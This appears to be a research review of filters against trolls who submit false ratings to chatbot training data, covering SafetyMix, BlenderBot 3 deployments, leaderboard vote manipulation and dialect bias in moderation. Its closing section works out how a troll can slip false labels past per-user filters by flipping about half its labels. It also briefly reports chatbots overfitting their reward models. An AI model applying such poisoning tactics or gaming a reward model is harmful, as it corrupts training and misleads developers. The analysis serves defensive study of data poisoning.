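Each run has ten trolls, so catching or missing one changes the recall of per-user removal by about ten points. The test set is also small. Only 100 of its messages are unsafe, and they determine half of the error rate, so each one missed adds half a point. For a single classifier with an error of 20%, the choice of test messages alone gives a standard error of about two points, and the choice of training messages adds more. Averaging over runs reduces the uncertainty from the training messages but not from the test messages, which are the same in every run. Comparisons between filters are somewhat more reliable than this implies, because an unusually hard test message is hard for all of them.

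The published tables don't include the spread between runs. A fall from 31% to 12% is too large to dismiss as chance, but the difference between the combined method's 12% and soft PURR's 15% could be chance, especially as soft PURR had half as many runs. The combined method's lead is more convincing because it holds against all six kinds of troll. Soft PURR removed almost none of the safe trolls' false labels, and its four-point improvement against them could well be noise. The 17-point gap in the gaslight result for per-user removal is harder to attribute to chance, but the result would still be worth repeating before anyone bases a theory on it.

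The simulated users are also more predictable than real ones. Helpers never make mistakes, and every troll in a run behaves the same way. Half the users are trolls in every comparison, compared with roughly 30% in the BlenderBot 3 deployment. This larger share could make filtering look more useful than it would be with fewer trolls, because there is more damage to undo, but it could also make the filters look worse, because their judging models learn from labels that are up to half false. When Ju and colleagues trained without a filter and varied the share of false labels, the error rose steadily with that share and reached about 50%, no better than guessing, when half the labels were false.

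SafetyMix tests classifiers, and their error is only indirect evidence of how a chatbot trained on filtered conversations would behave. A current language model might resist the gaslight trolls better than this small classifier, but trolls could then switch to subjects the newer model handles poorly. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility with this benchmark.

### Reruns and later use

No one appears to have published a replication of the SafetyMix comparison. The closest work is Ilagan's 2023 study of a different method, which used the same source of messages, the same training and validation sizes and the same 1,000 test messages. But Ilagan gave the validation messages correct labels, added a 5% error rate for helpers and compared the method only with a majority vote. Ilagan's results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the ranking of the filters.

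Ju and colleagues released most of what anyone needs to repeat the comparison, including the data, a training recipe and code for generating each kind of troll, with an adjustable share of flipped labels. Meta's two papers give different formulas for soft PURR. Ju and colleagues average the scores of the user's other messages, while *BlenderBot 3* adds them up and multiplies the sum by α. Using the sum would favour people who send more messages, even if their labels are no more reliable.

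The computing time is modest. Ilagan trained 160 classifiers (16 combinations of settings, with five runs and two methods each) in about 12 hours, or four and a half minutes per classifier, although Ilagan cut training short to save time. A three-fold filter needs five classifiers per run, so fifty runs of one filter against one kind of troll would take about 19 hours at that speed, not counting time to tune thresholds.

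## Results on real BlenderBot 3 users

Ju and colleagues simulated the users in SafetyMix, so every troll followed a fixed rule. Real users of BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, chose what to type and what to rate. Meta's researchers used data from these users to test whether judging people by their record helps to find bad messages and whether it improves a reward model.

### Who took part

Meta opened the BlenderBot 3 website on 5 August 2022. The model had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet. A banner warned that the model had flaws, and a checkbox let users keep a conversation out of the research data. Xu and colleagues based their experiments on the 227,637 conversations (about 5.2 million messages) that users shared up to 17 November.

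About 31% of users rated at least one response. Roughly 2% of the bot's messages got a thumbs up and another 2% a thumbs down. Users who clicked thumbs down could give a reason, and most chose "nonsensical" or "off topic". Fewer than one in 20 chose "inappropriate".

The estimate that about 30% of participants were adversarial depends on a safety classifier and a fairly arbitrary cutoff. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. The average conversation had 23 messages, so two flagged messages were enough. This cutoff makes 26% of conversations adversarial, compared with 42% at a cutoff of 2% and 47% at 1%.

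Publicity also affected the share of hostile users, which was far lower in a small trial that Meta ran before the launch with people who came through advertisements. After news articles and social media posts appeared, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive. Another chatbot could easily attract a very different share of trolls.

### Finding bad messages

For the first test, Ju and colleagues took 527 messages that people typed in 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and by majority vote they rated 31% of the messages poor. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, and the rest had other faults, such as being off topic or making no sense.

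The users had not labelled their own messages, so there were no labels to compare with a model's predictions. Ju and colleagues instead used an existing safety classifier, trained on Dinan and colleagues' messages and on Wikipedia comments. They took its estimate of how likely a message was to be safe as the trust score. Per-example scoring used only this score, while soft PURR also used the scores of the user's other messages.

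Soft PURR had the better combination of precision and recall at several settings of α, the weight on the message's own score. Ju and colleagues published this result only as a plot, without numerical values or margins of error. If 31% of the 527 messages were bad, recall is measured on about 160 messages and has a sampling error of up to four percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

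Most of the bad messages contained nothing unsafe, so a safety classifier could not recognize them directly. But rude people also write more messages that are bad in other ways. Xu and colleagues found that 14% of human messages in adversarial conversations ignored what the bot had just said and 8% made no sense, compared with 9% and 5% in standard conversations. A user's low average score is therefore some evidence that their harmless-looking messages are bad too, which may explain part of soft PURR's advantage.

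The test covers only detection, because Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered messages. On SafetyMix, finding more of the bad data did not always produce a better classifier. They also left out per-user+example removal, which had done best on SafetyMix.

### How good the ratings were

The second test came from BlenderBot 3x, Meta's 2023 update of the chatbot. Xu and colleagues first had crowdworkers judge samples of the bot's responses, again by majority vote, and compared these judgments with what users had clicked.

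| User's reaction | Share of responses that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

When these figures are weighted by how often users gave each reason, crowdworkers would have approved of about half the responses users disliked. They would have disagreed with about 30% of all ratings, including thumbs up. Trolling explains only some of the disagreement, since ratings from adversarial conversations were not much less accurate than the rest. People often disagree about whether a reply in a casual chat is good, and a filter aimed at trolls can't do much about that.

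### Filtering compared with paying for labels

Xu and colleagues set aside 84% of their 94,428 thumbs ratings for training. They trained a reward model with 400 million parameters, with and without per-user removal, and tested both versions on messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed. They also measured how well the models distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones, using standard messages from Dinan and colleagues.

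| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings after per-user removal | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' ratings and public safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering eliminated about 7% of the reward model's errors, lowering its error rate by 1.3 percentage points from 19.3%. Replacing the users' ratings with 22,928 crowdworker labels, also split between training and testing, eliminated 42% of the errors.

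The gain from filtering is small, and chance could account for much of it. If the test messages came from the 8% of crowdworker labels set aside for testing, there were at most about 1,800 of them, so the 1.3-point gain is at most about 24 messages. The sampling error on a single accuracy figure would be nearly a point. Testing both models on the same messages makes the comparison more reliable than that error suggests, but Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also don't report the threshold or the number of ratings they deleted. They didn't compare per-user removal with per-example removal or with deleting users at random.

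Adding the filtered ratings to the crowdworkers' labels raised accuracy on good and bad messages by 0.4 points, too small a gain to mean much, and lowered accuracy on safety by 2.8 points. The drop may be because users were mostly rating something other than safety, since only about 2% of all their ratings were complaints about inappropriate responses. The public safety datasets more than made up for the loss, although they included data from the same source as the safety test.

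Xu and colleagues also varied the number of paid labels, with and without about 80,000 unfiltered user ratings, and measured the results on the validation set.

| Paid labels | Without users' ratings | With users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.7% |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Xu and colleagues found that 1,931 paid labels did slightly better than 80,000 user ratings, even after filtering. Typically three crowdworkers judged each message, so those labels represent roughly 5,800 individual judgements. Adding all the user ratings to the 1,931 labels raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while buying another 1,931 labels raised it by 1.8. Beyond about 7,700 paid labels, adding the ratings made almost no difference.

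The paid labels had an advantage in this comparison. Crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test, so a model trained on their labels learned their tastes. Nearly a third of their labels were for messages that humans had written, which users could not rate. Even so, a developer who can afford a few thousand labels should probably buy them before working on a better filter. A developer without that budget can use per-user removal, whose only drawbacks are the computing time and any honest ratings it deletes.

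Paid labels also go out of date as the chatbot and its users change, so the trusted set needs regular additions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on annotators' preferences up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the preferences in its most recent batch, but with only 57.2% of those in the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the October labels to the training data raised agreement on the October batch to 72.1%.

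### Relabelling instead of removing

A developer with a good reward model can replace doubtful ratings with the model's predictions instead of deleting them, which keeps the honest parts of a troll's conversations in the training data. For BlenderBot 3, the reward model could label about 2.8 million bot messages, while users had supplied only 94,428 ratings.

On SafetyMix, flipping suspicious labels worked better than removing them, but only against some kinds of troll. Relabelling makes more sense when the model judging the labels has trusted data, but it reduces false labels only if that model makes fewer mistakes than the users do. Xu and colleagues' full reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, users' ratings and safety datasets, was wrong about 12.5% of the time on messages where all the crowdworkers agreed. Its error rate on more disputed messages would be higher, but it could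 rise a good deal and still be below the users' 30%.

Xu and colleagues compared training methods on the small, three-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. When it was trained on the full reward model's labels, 90.4% of its responses were scored as good, compared with 85.1% when it was trained directly on users' ratings. Using a reward model trained only on users' ratings gave 89.5%, so most of the improvement did not require paid labels.

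The full reward model both assigned the training labels and scored the trained chatbot, so a chatbot that learned the reward model's quirks would score well even if people liked it no better. Word overlap with lab members' responses also rose, from 15.22 to 17.48.

Nie and colleagues saw engagement fall when their character chatbot fit its reward model too closely. One version beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, according to a reward model trained on user traffic. But when they released it to a sample of users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

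It is also unclear how much of BlenderBot 3's gain came from corrected ratings and how much from new ones. Relabelling only the responses that users had rated would have separated the two effects and allowed a direct comparison with removing the ratings that differed from the reward model's. Nobody has run that comparison on this data.

Relabelling did not make the small chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2% of the original model's responses were safe, compared with 59.8% after training on the reward model's labels. Xu and colleagues raised the share of safe responses to 99.6% by adding training examples in which the chatbot politely changes the subject after an unsafe exchange, and others that discourage it from changing the subject in ordinary conversation.

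### The final model

Xu and colleagues then trained the full 175-billion-parameter model. They labelled the deployment data with the reward model and a new safety classifier, and kept only labels with a probability above 80%. They also discarded thumbs-up examples from users who had produced unsafe messages. This is another user-level filter, based on whether users' conversations are safe instead of how often they disagree with a model.

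Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new model's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Users of the public site seemed to agree, giving a thumbs up to 3.47% of the new model's messages and 2.12% of the original's, and a thumbs down to 1.40% and 1.63% respectively.

None of this improvement can be attributed to user filtering, because Xu and colleagues did not train a version without it. The new model also had cleaned-up text, extra rules for spotting repetition and bad punctuation, and three rounds of training on labelled responses. The crowdworkers' comparison used only conversations that were safe up to that point, so it would have missed much of the harm trolls might have done.

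Meta released the conversations for other researchers to use. Xu and colleagues included an option that keeps only conversations in which the human never triggered the safety classifier. This option would make a controlled comparison fairly easy to set up, although it filters by conversation and not by a user's whole history.

### Deployments since 2023

No published account from 2024 to 2026 appears to describe a developer of a deployed chatbot discarding chats or ratings because the user seems untrustworthy. Companies may do this without saying so, since describing a filter helps people evade it. The published accounts describe other ways of limiting the damage such users can do.

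In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. They cite BlenderBot 3x as a precedent and acknowledge that user feedback is sometimes adversarial. Their reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals because users seldom send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Removing such examples with a safety classifier hardly helped, so they did no major filtering and deliberately kept adversarial examples. They relied on separate reward models for safety and helpfulness to counteract bad behavior learned from user feedback.

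This worked only partly. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, because users often send a heart at the end of a chat. Separate rewards also protect only against the problems they measure. The heart-based reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, so it would give little protection against a troll who rewarded a false claim.

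Nie and colleagues gave users' reactions a much smaller role. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The researchers used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help choose among candidate responses for fine-tuning. They filtered the conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and allowed no single character to supply more than 3% of the data. That cap limits the influence of trolls who gather around one character, but it doesn't limit a troll who spreads messages across many characters.

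Jackson and colleagues don't mention any filtering by user at Cursor. The tests the company runs before each release can catch a general decline in quality, but will probably miss a planted behaviour that they don't cover.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), whose authors include Jing Xu and Jason Weston of the BlenderBot 3x team, goes a little further with WildChat, a collection of public chat logs. It drops users with fewer than three conversations, who reveal too little about themselves, and those with more than 100, who are often running automated programs. A language model then selects users who give meaningful feedback. This user-level filtering selects for usefulness more than honesty, so a troll who writes detailed and plausible false corrections might well pass.

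*WildReward* (2026) also relabels single examples. It trains a reward model on about 186,000 responses, using what users wrote next as a sign of how satisfied they were. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so the method corrects the negative labels on such refusals. These corrections were few but significantly improved the reward model's results on safety tests.

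#### Screening voters on a leaderboard

The clearest published test of screening real users by their record comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models, where visitors compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. A vote that few others share counts as evidence against the voter, and the evidence adds up. The site checks the total at five random points in a user's first 100 votes, so people can't time their bad votes around the checks.

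The published formula misses unusual votes for the first model. It calculates the share of earlier votes that favored the second model at least as strongly as the new vote. A vote for the first model always gets a share of 100%, so it never counts against the voter.

The researchers tried the test on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose messages were highly repetitive or meaningless, such as someone who typed "hi" 100 times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, for a precision of 93%. It missed the other 12 abnormal users, for a recall of 52%. Those 12 behaved abnormally only some of the time, much like part-time trolls. The researchers had identified the abnormal users by reading their messages, so the test set contained nobody who had taken care to look normal.

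*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examines attackers who want to change a model's ranking. They can identify which model wrote an anonymous response more than 95% of the time, then consistently vote for or against that model. In an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and its developers worked with the researchers on further defences that make such an attack substantially more expensive.

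## The cost of discarding honest data

A filter loses honest data when it removes an honest user by mistake or deletes a troll's correct examples along with the false ones. It can also make a useful kind of data rare, such as messages in a certain dialect, even when the total loss is small.

### Filtering data that has no trolls

Ju and colleagues ran their filters on SafetyMix data that came only from helpers. Every label was correct, so a filter could not improve the data. Without a filter, the classifier's error was 4%. Per-example removal and the combined per-user+example method raised it to 5%, while per-user removal and flipping suspicious labels raised it to 6%. Soft PURR and soft bootstrapping left it at 4%.

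A rise from 4% to 6% is equivalent to missing four more of the 100 unsafe test messages, and the published table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs. The protection is worth this small increase, given that standard trolls raised the unfiltered error to 31%. But the validation labels were also correct in this test, so a threshold that removed many helpers would have scored badly during tuning. If trolls had supplied some of those labels, such a threshold would have been harder to notice.

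The detection figures from SafetyMix also give a rough estimate of how much good data a filter loses by deleting whole users. Against standard trolls, per-user removal deleted about 82 of the 200 messages, and about 27 of these had correct labels. If the trolls it caught had flipped 80% of their labels, about 14 of the 27 came from trolls and 13 from helpers. Against trolls who mark everything safe, it deleted about 50 correctly labeled messages, nearly all of them from trolls.

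Even perfect filtering, which removes exactly the 80 or so false labels of standard trolls, gives an error of 8%, twice the error with helpers only. Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of data. The number of messages lost can't be the whole reason, because perfect removal of gaslight trolls takes out about 100 messages and gives an error of only 5%. With sets this small, some of the difference is probably due to chance.

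### When trolls are rare

Half the users in SafetyMix are trolls. When trolls are rarer, honest people make up a larger share of the users that an equally accurate filter removes.

In the earlier ten-label example, per-user removal catches 81% of trolls and wrongly removes 0.6% of helpers. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users and 2% are trolls. The filter removes about 163 of the 200 trolls and 62 of the 9,800 helpers, so 72% of the people it removes are trolls.

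If each user supplies only three labels, two disagreements are enough to exceed the threshold of one half. The judging model is wrong 20% of the time, so a helper's chance of at least two disagreements is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The filter now removes about 1,019 helpers and 152 trolls, so only 13% of the people it removes are trolls. The table repeats the calculation for other record lengths and for a chatbot where 30% of users are trolls, roughly the share in the BlenderBot 3 deployment.

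| Labels per user | Helpers removed | Trolls removed | Trolls among removed users, if 2% are trolls | Trolls among removed users, if 30% are trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% | 6% | 59% |
| 3 | 10% | 76% | 13% | 76% |
| 5 | 6% | 81% | 22% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 81% | 72% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 93% | 97% | over 99% |

If 2% of users are trolls and each user gives ten labels, the developer loses about one honest label from a helper for every two false labels removed. The loss rises to nearly eight honest labels for every false one if each user gives only three labels.

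Real records can be this short. BlenderBot 3 conversations with any ratings had between two and three on average. People who came back several times would have longer records, but Xu and colleagues don't report the number of ratings per user.

Losing a tenth of the helpers may not matter if the losses are random and the developer has plenty of data. When Xu and colleagues trained their reward model only on paid labels, it was 88.6% accurate with 15,450 labels and 88.0% accurate with 17,381, so adding an eighth more data made no measurable difference. The loss matters more when the discarded data comes mainly from certain people or concerns certain subjects.

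### Rude users who rate honestly

Xu and colleagues' data suggests that discarding every conversation in which the user was abusive would throw away many sound ratings. Their crowdworkers judged the bot's responses in standard conversations and in adversarial ones, where a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages.

| User's reaction | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
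|---|---|---|
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Crowdworkers agreed with 80.9% of the likes in adversarial conversations and 91.7% of those in standard ones. But 76.6% of the unrated responses in adversarial conversations were also good, so liked responses there were only 4.3 percentage points more likely to be good than unrated ones, compared with 6.9 points in standard conversations.

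Dislikes lost less of their reliability in adversarial conversations. An "off topic" complaint lowered the chance that a response was good by 41 percentage points in adversarial conversations and 46 in standard ones. When each kind of rating is weighted by how often people used it, crowdworkers agreed with about 67% of all ratings in adversarial conversations and 72% in standard ones. Deleting the adversarial conversations would discard about a fifth of all ratings, even though those ratings were only slightly less reliable than the rest. These averages could still hide a small group of deliberate liars among many people who were rude but honest.

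### Practice in handling hostility

Adversarial conversations also show where a chatbot fails. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of BlenderBot 3's responses inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in standard ones. Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total but, at those rates, contained about 62% of the bot's inappropriate responses.

Xu and colleagues taught the chatbot to change the subject politely by using conversations in which it had responded unsafely. They kept everything before the unsafe response as the prompt and replaced only the response. A developer who had deleted every hostile conversation would have few such prompts, so the chatbot would get little practice in responding to abuse before its release.

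The classifier that screens the bot's responses needs hostile data too. After Xu and colleagues added labelled examples from the deployment to its training data, its F1 score for recognizing unsafe messages from the deployment rose from 51.4 to 98.4. This comparison was unfair to the old classifier, which had screened the bot during the deployment, so the unsafe responses in the data were the ones it had missed. On Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages, the new classifier's score was lower, at 78.7 compared with 86.2 for the old one.

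Developers can avoid much of this loss by treating prompts and responses differently. An abusive message can stay in the training data as a prompt, as long as the response to it is good and the developer doesn't train the chatbot to imitate the message.

### Whose messages look toxic

Toxicity classifiers make mistakes more often for some groups of people than for others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence, starting with a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. That study found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English.

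Judging people by their whole record can magnify differences in how often a classifier wrongly flags their messages. The average BlenderBot 3 conversation had about 11 human messages, and two flagged messages were enough for it to count as adversarial. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of a polite person's messages, the chance of at least two flags in 11 messages is 0.5%. If it wrongly flags 2%, the chance is 2.0%. Doubling the error rate therefore nearly quadruples the number of polite people treated as hostile.

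More recent studies have found similar problems in other filters. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs (insults a group has adopted for its own friendly use) and too many replies arguing against hate, but missed a lot of hate expressed in coded language.

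*Data Caricatures* (2025) examined 16 automated filters for preparing web text to train language models. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than the English typical of white Americans. Keeping everything that resembles the dialect would also be a poor solution. In one large web collection, annotators judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect probably weren't written by native speakers, and many of these texts exaggerated it.

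Filters may wrongly flag more or fewer requests in a dialect than in standard American English, depending on the filter and the dialect. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026, *Not Safe for All*) used a language model to rewrite the same image-generation requests in five dialects, then tested filters that screen such requests. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typos that changed the text by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

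Larger language models have not solved the problem of reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the communities concerned. None reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, were fairly old by 2026.

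Evidence also suggests that current models treat different groups more evenly when the wording is the same. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four recent language models 421 sentence templates in which only the name of the group changed. Differences in how often the models wrongly flagged harmless sentences largely disappeared. The apparent gaps in the wider test came from reclaimed slurs, which it included only for some groups. But two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The templates didn't vary the dialect, so the study doesn't show whether these models still penalize people for how they write.

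#### Filters based on disagreement

A filter that compares users' ratings with a model's predictions can also be unfair to speakers of a dialect, even if it never measures toxicity. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of responses with a known preference, then on the same pairs and prompts translated into African American English. All 17 were less accurate on the translated versions, by an average of four percentage points.

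In the ten-label example, if the judging model's accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, the share of helpers wrongly removed would rise from 0.6% to 1.6%. A seven-point drop to 73% accuracy, the largest drop that Mire and colleagues found, would raise that share to 2.9%. The effect on thumbs ratings may be smaller, because Mire and colleagues translated both the prompts and the responses, but a chatbot often answers in standard English whatever dialect the user writes in.

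### Honest raters in the minority

Disagreement filters treat an unusual rating as evidence of bad faith, but the person who disagrees may know something the others don't. In Sap and colleagues' 2019 study, telling annotators the likely dialect of a tweet made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. An annotator who recognized the dialect without being told could be in the minority, and a disagreement filter would count their correct labels against them.

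The majority may also be prejudiced. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study, also by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. If such annotators outnumber the others, a model trained on their labels will reproduce their judgments and flag anyone who disagrees.

Other disagreements are about values. People can honestly differ over whether a joke about religion is acceptable, or how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who asks for criticism. Removing the smaller group's data makes the dataset look more consistent, but the reward model then learns only the larger group's preferences.

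*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how often filters mistake disagreement for bad work. It used two datasets in which quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated the same 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their own opinions. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the participants using three common methods, based on agreement or estimated reliability, and removed the lowest scorers.

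On the opinion survey, none of the methods classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language ratings, two of the three methods did better than removing nobody. Although 15% of the raters were spammers, these two methods worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters. On both datasets, removing more than about 5% moved the average rating further from the honest raters' average.

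Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, so methods that look for erratic answers often removed honest people who disagreed. These spammers had failed quality checks and were not necessarily trying to mislead anyone, so a coordinated group of trolls might be easier to spot. Still, the results are a good reason not to have a filter remove 15% of raters just because the developer believes 15% are dishonest.

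### Poison that targets the same groups

Leaving the data unfiltered would not necessarily be fairer, because poisoned data can harm the same groups. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned language models on data that included racist responses to prompts in African American English. When these responses made up about 5% of the data, a three-billion-parameter model scored 35.1 for toxicity on prompts in the dialect and 4.5 on the same prompts in standard English. With no poisoned data, the scores were 5.3 and 0.8.

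The effect was erratic. With a larger set of clean data, the same model scored 16.6 on dialect prompts when 0.33% of the data was poisoned, but only 2.4 when 1.31% was poisoned, so the size of the harm at any given level of poisoning is uncertain. But in both of the Llama models that Abbas and colleagues studied most closely, toxicity was higher for the dialect than for standard English at every level.

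Loosening a filter can hurt the people the change is meant to help. Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongly flagging a community's ordinary speech and failing to protect that community from abuse often have the same cause, which is that the system judges harm by vocabulary. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service hardly ever flagged harmless requests in standard English, but caught only 30.0% of the harmful ones. It caught 26.9% of harmful requests in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

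A biased filter can increase the share of poisoned examples in the data. Suppose the training data contains 100 honest examples and five poisoned ones in a particular dialect. If a filter removes 40 of the honest examples and misses all five poisoned ones, the poisoned share of the remaining examples in that dialect rises from 4.8% to 7.7%.

### Ways to lose less honest data

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum record length before removing anyone. In the example with 2% trolls, this avoids most of the mistakes that occur with three labels per user. But when most people rate only a few responses, it exempts most users from the filter. A developer can instead require stronger evidence for short records. If the filter removes users with three labels only when all three disagree with the model, it removes 0.8% of helpers instead of 10%, but it catches only 31% of trolls instead of 76%.

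More labels per user help only when the model's mistakes are random. If the model is wrong 60% of the time about people who write in a certain dialect, per-user removal deletes 63% of the helpers in that group when they have ten labels each, and 76% when they have 20. The share rises because most of the additional labels are wrong too.

Giving suspected users less weight instead of removing them has a limited benefit. In the three-label example, false labels make up 1.6% of the data before filtering and 0.3% after suspected users are removed. Counting their labels at a quarter of the normal weight instead leaves false labels at 0.7% and reduces the share of helpers' data lost from 10% to 8%. The main advantage is that a group the filter misjudges still has some influence on the model.

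The weights can also favour dissent. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that, on subjective tasks, researchers could give more weight to items that only one annotator flags as a problem, or to annotators from minority groups. This is reasonable when researchers recruit the annotators themselves, but on a public chatbot it would give extra influence to a troll who marks everything unsafe.

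Human review can correct mistakes that a model makes repeatedly about the same people. At five minutes per user, reviewing the 225 people flagged in the ten-label example takes about 19 hours, and reviewing the 1,171 in the three-label example takes about 98. Reviewers may share the model's biases, so they should know which dialect they are reading, and some of them should speak it. *Data Caricatures* recommends involving speakers of African American English in choosing training data. Some disagreement will remain, since the paper's annotators knew the dialect well but agreed no more often than chance about which texts reinforced stereotypes.

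Review also means reading private conversations. Ju and colleagues suggest that volunteers could judge suspected trolls, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism. They didn't test this, and it would be hard to use for chats that people expect to stay private.

Appeals are less promising, because a user whose ratings a company quietly ignores won't notice and has little reason to complain. The company could notify every user whose ratings it discards, but this would also help trolls learn what gets them caught. Appeals make more sense when the company also suspends the account, because an honest user then has something to gain by appealing.

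Retraining the filter on a better mix of dialects addresses the bias more directly. Kim and colleagues reduced differences in how one filter treated dialects by drawing equal numbers of training examples from each, even when the full dataset was mostly standard English. Their examples were machine-translated, so a developer would need some real messages in each dialect to confirm the result. The developer could also use those messages to test the filter before every training run. If it rejects 2% of honest messages in standard English and 6% in another dialect, the developer can correct it before deleting anyone's data.

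## Attackers who behave like ordinary users

Measures that spare honest users also leave more room for a careful troll. Rewording toxic messages got many of them past a filter that checks each message separately. An attacker can exploit a filter that scores whole users by mixing false ratings with honest ones, building a good record before submitting false ratings, or spreading them over many accounts.

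### Mixing honest labels with false ones

In the earlier ten-label example, trolls flipped 80% of their labels and the judging model was wrong 20% of the time. Per-user removal deleted anyone who disagreed with the model on six or more labels, which caught 81% of the trolls.

Now suppose a part-time troll flips only 30% of their labels. A label disagrees with the prediction when it is false and the model is right (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) or when it is true and the model is wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The probability of disagreement is therefore 0.38, and the chance of six or more disagreements in ten is 13%.

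This troll supplies three false labels instead of eight, but more of them reach the training set. The table shows the average number of false labels per troll that each filter leaves, with soft PURR set as before.

| Labels flipped | Trolls caught by per-user removal | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Soft PURR | Per-user+example removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
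| 50% | 38% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 81% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 97% | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

A troll facing per-user removal does best by flipping about half of their labels, which gets twice as many false labels through as flipping 80%. Against the combined method, no flipping rate gets much more than 0.75 through. Honest labels can save the troll's account from deletion, but the second step still checks each label separately.

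Checking the user's record and removing individual examples work best against different trolls. Per-example removal alone leaves only 0.6 false labels from the troll who flips 30% of labels, so checking the user's record first adds almost nothing. For the troll who flips 80%, checking the record first reduces the remaining false labels from 1.6 to about 0.5.

Lowering the threshold, θ, from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch 57% of the trolls who flip 30% of their labels, but it would also remove 12% of helpers. Longer records make a lower threshold safer. With 100 labels per user, a θ of 0.29 catches about 96% of these trolls and removes about 1% of helpers. If the developer leaves θ at 0.5, longer records help the trolls, because their disagreement rate settles near 38%, below the threshold. Per-user removal then catches 9% of them with 20 labels each and under 1% with 100.

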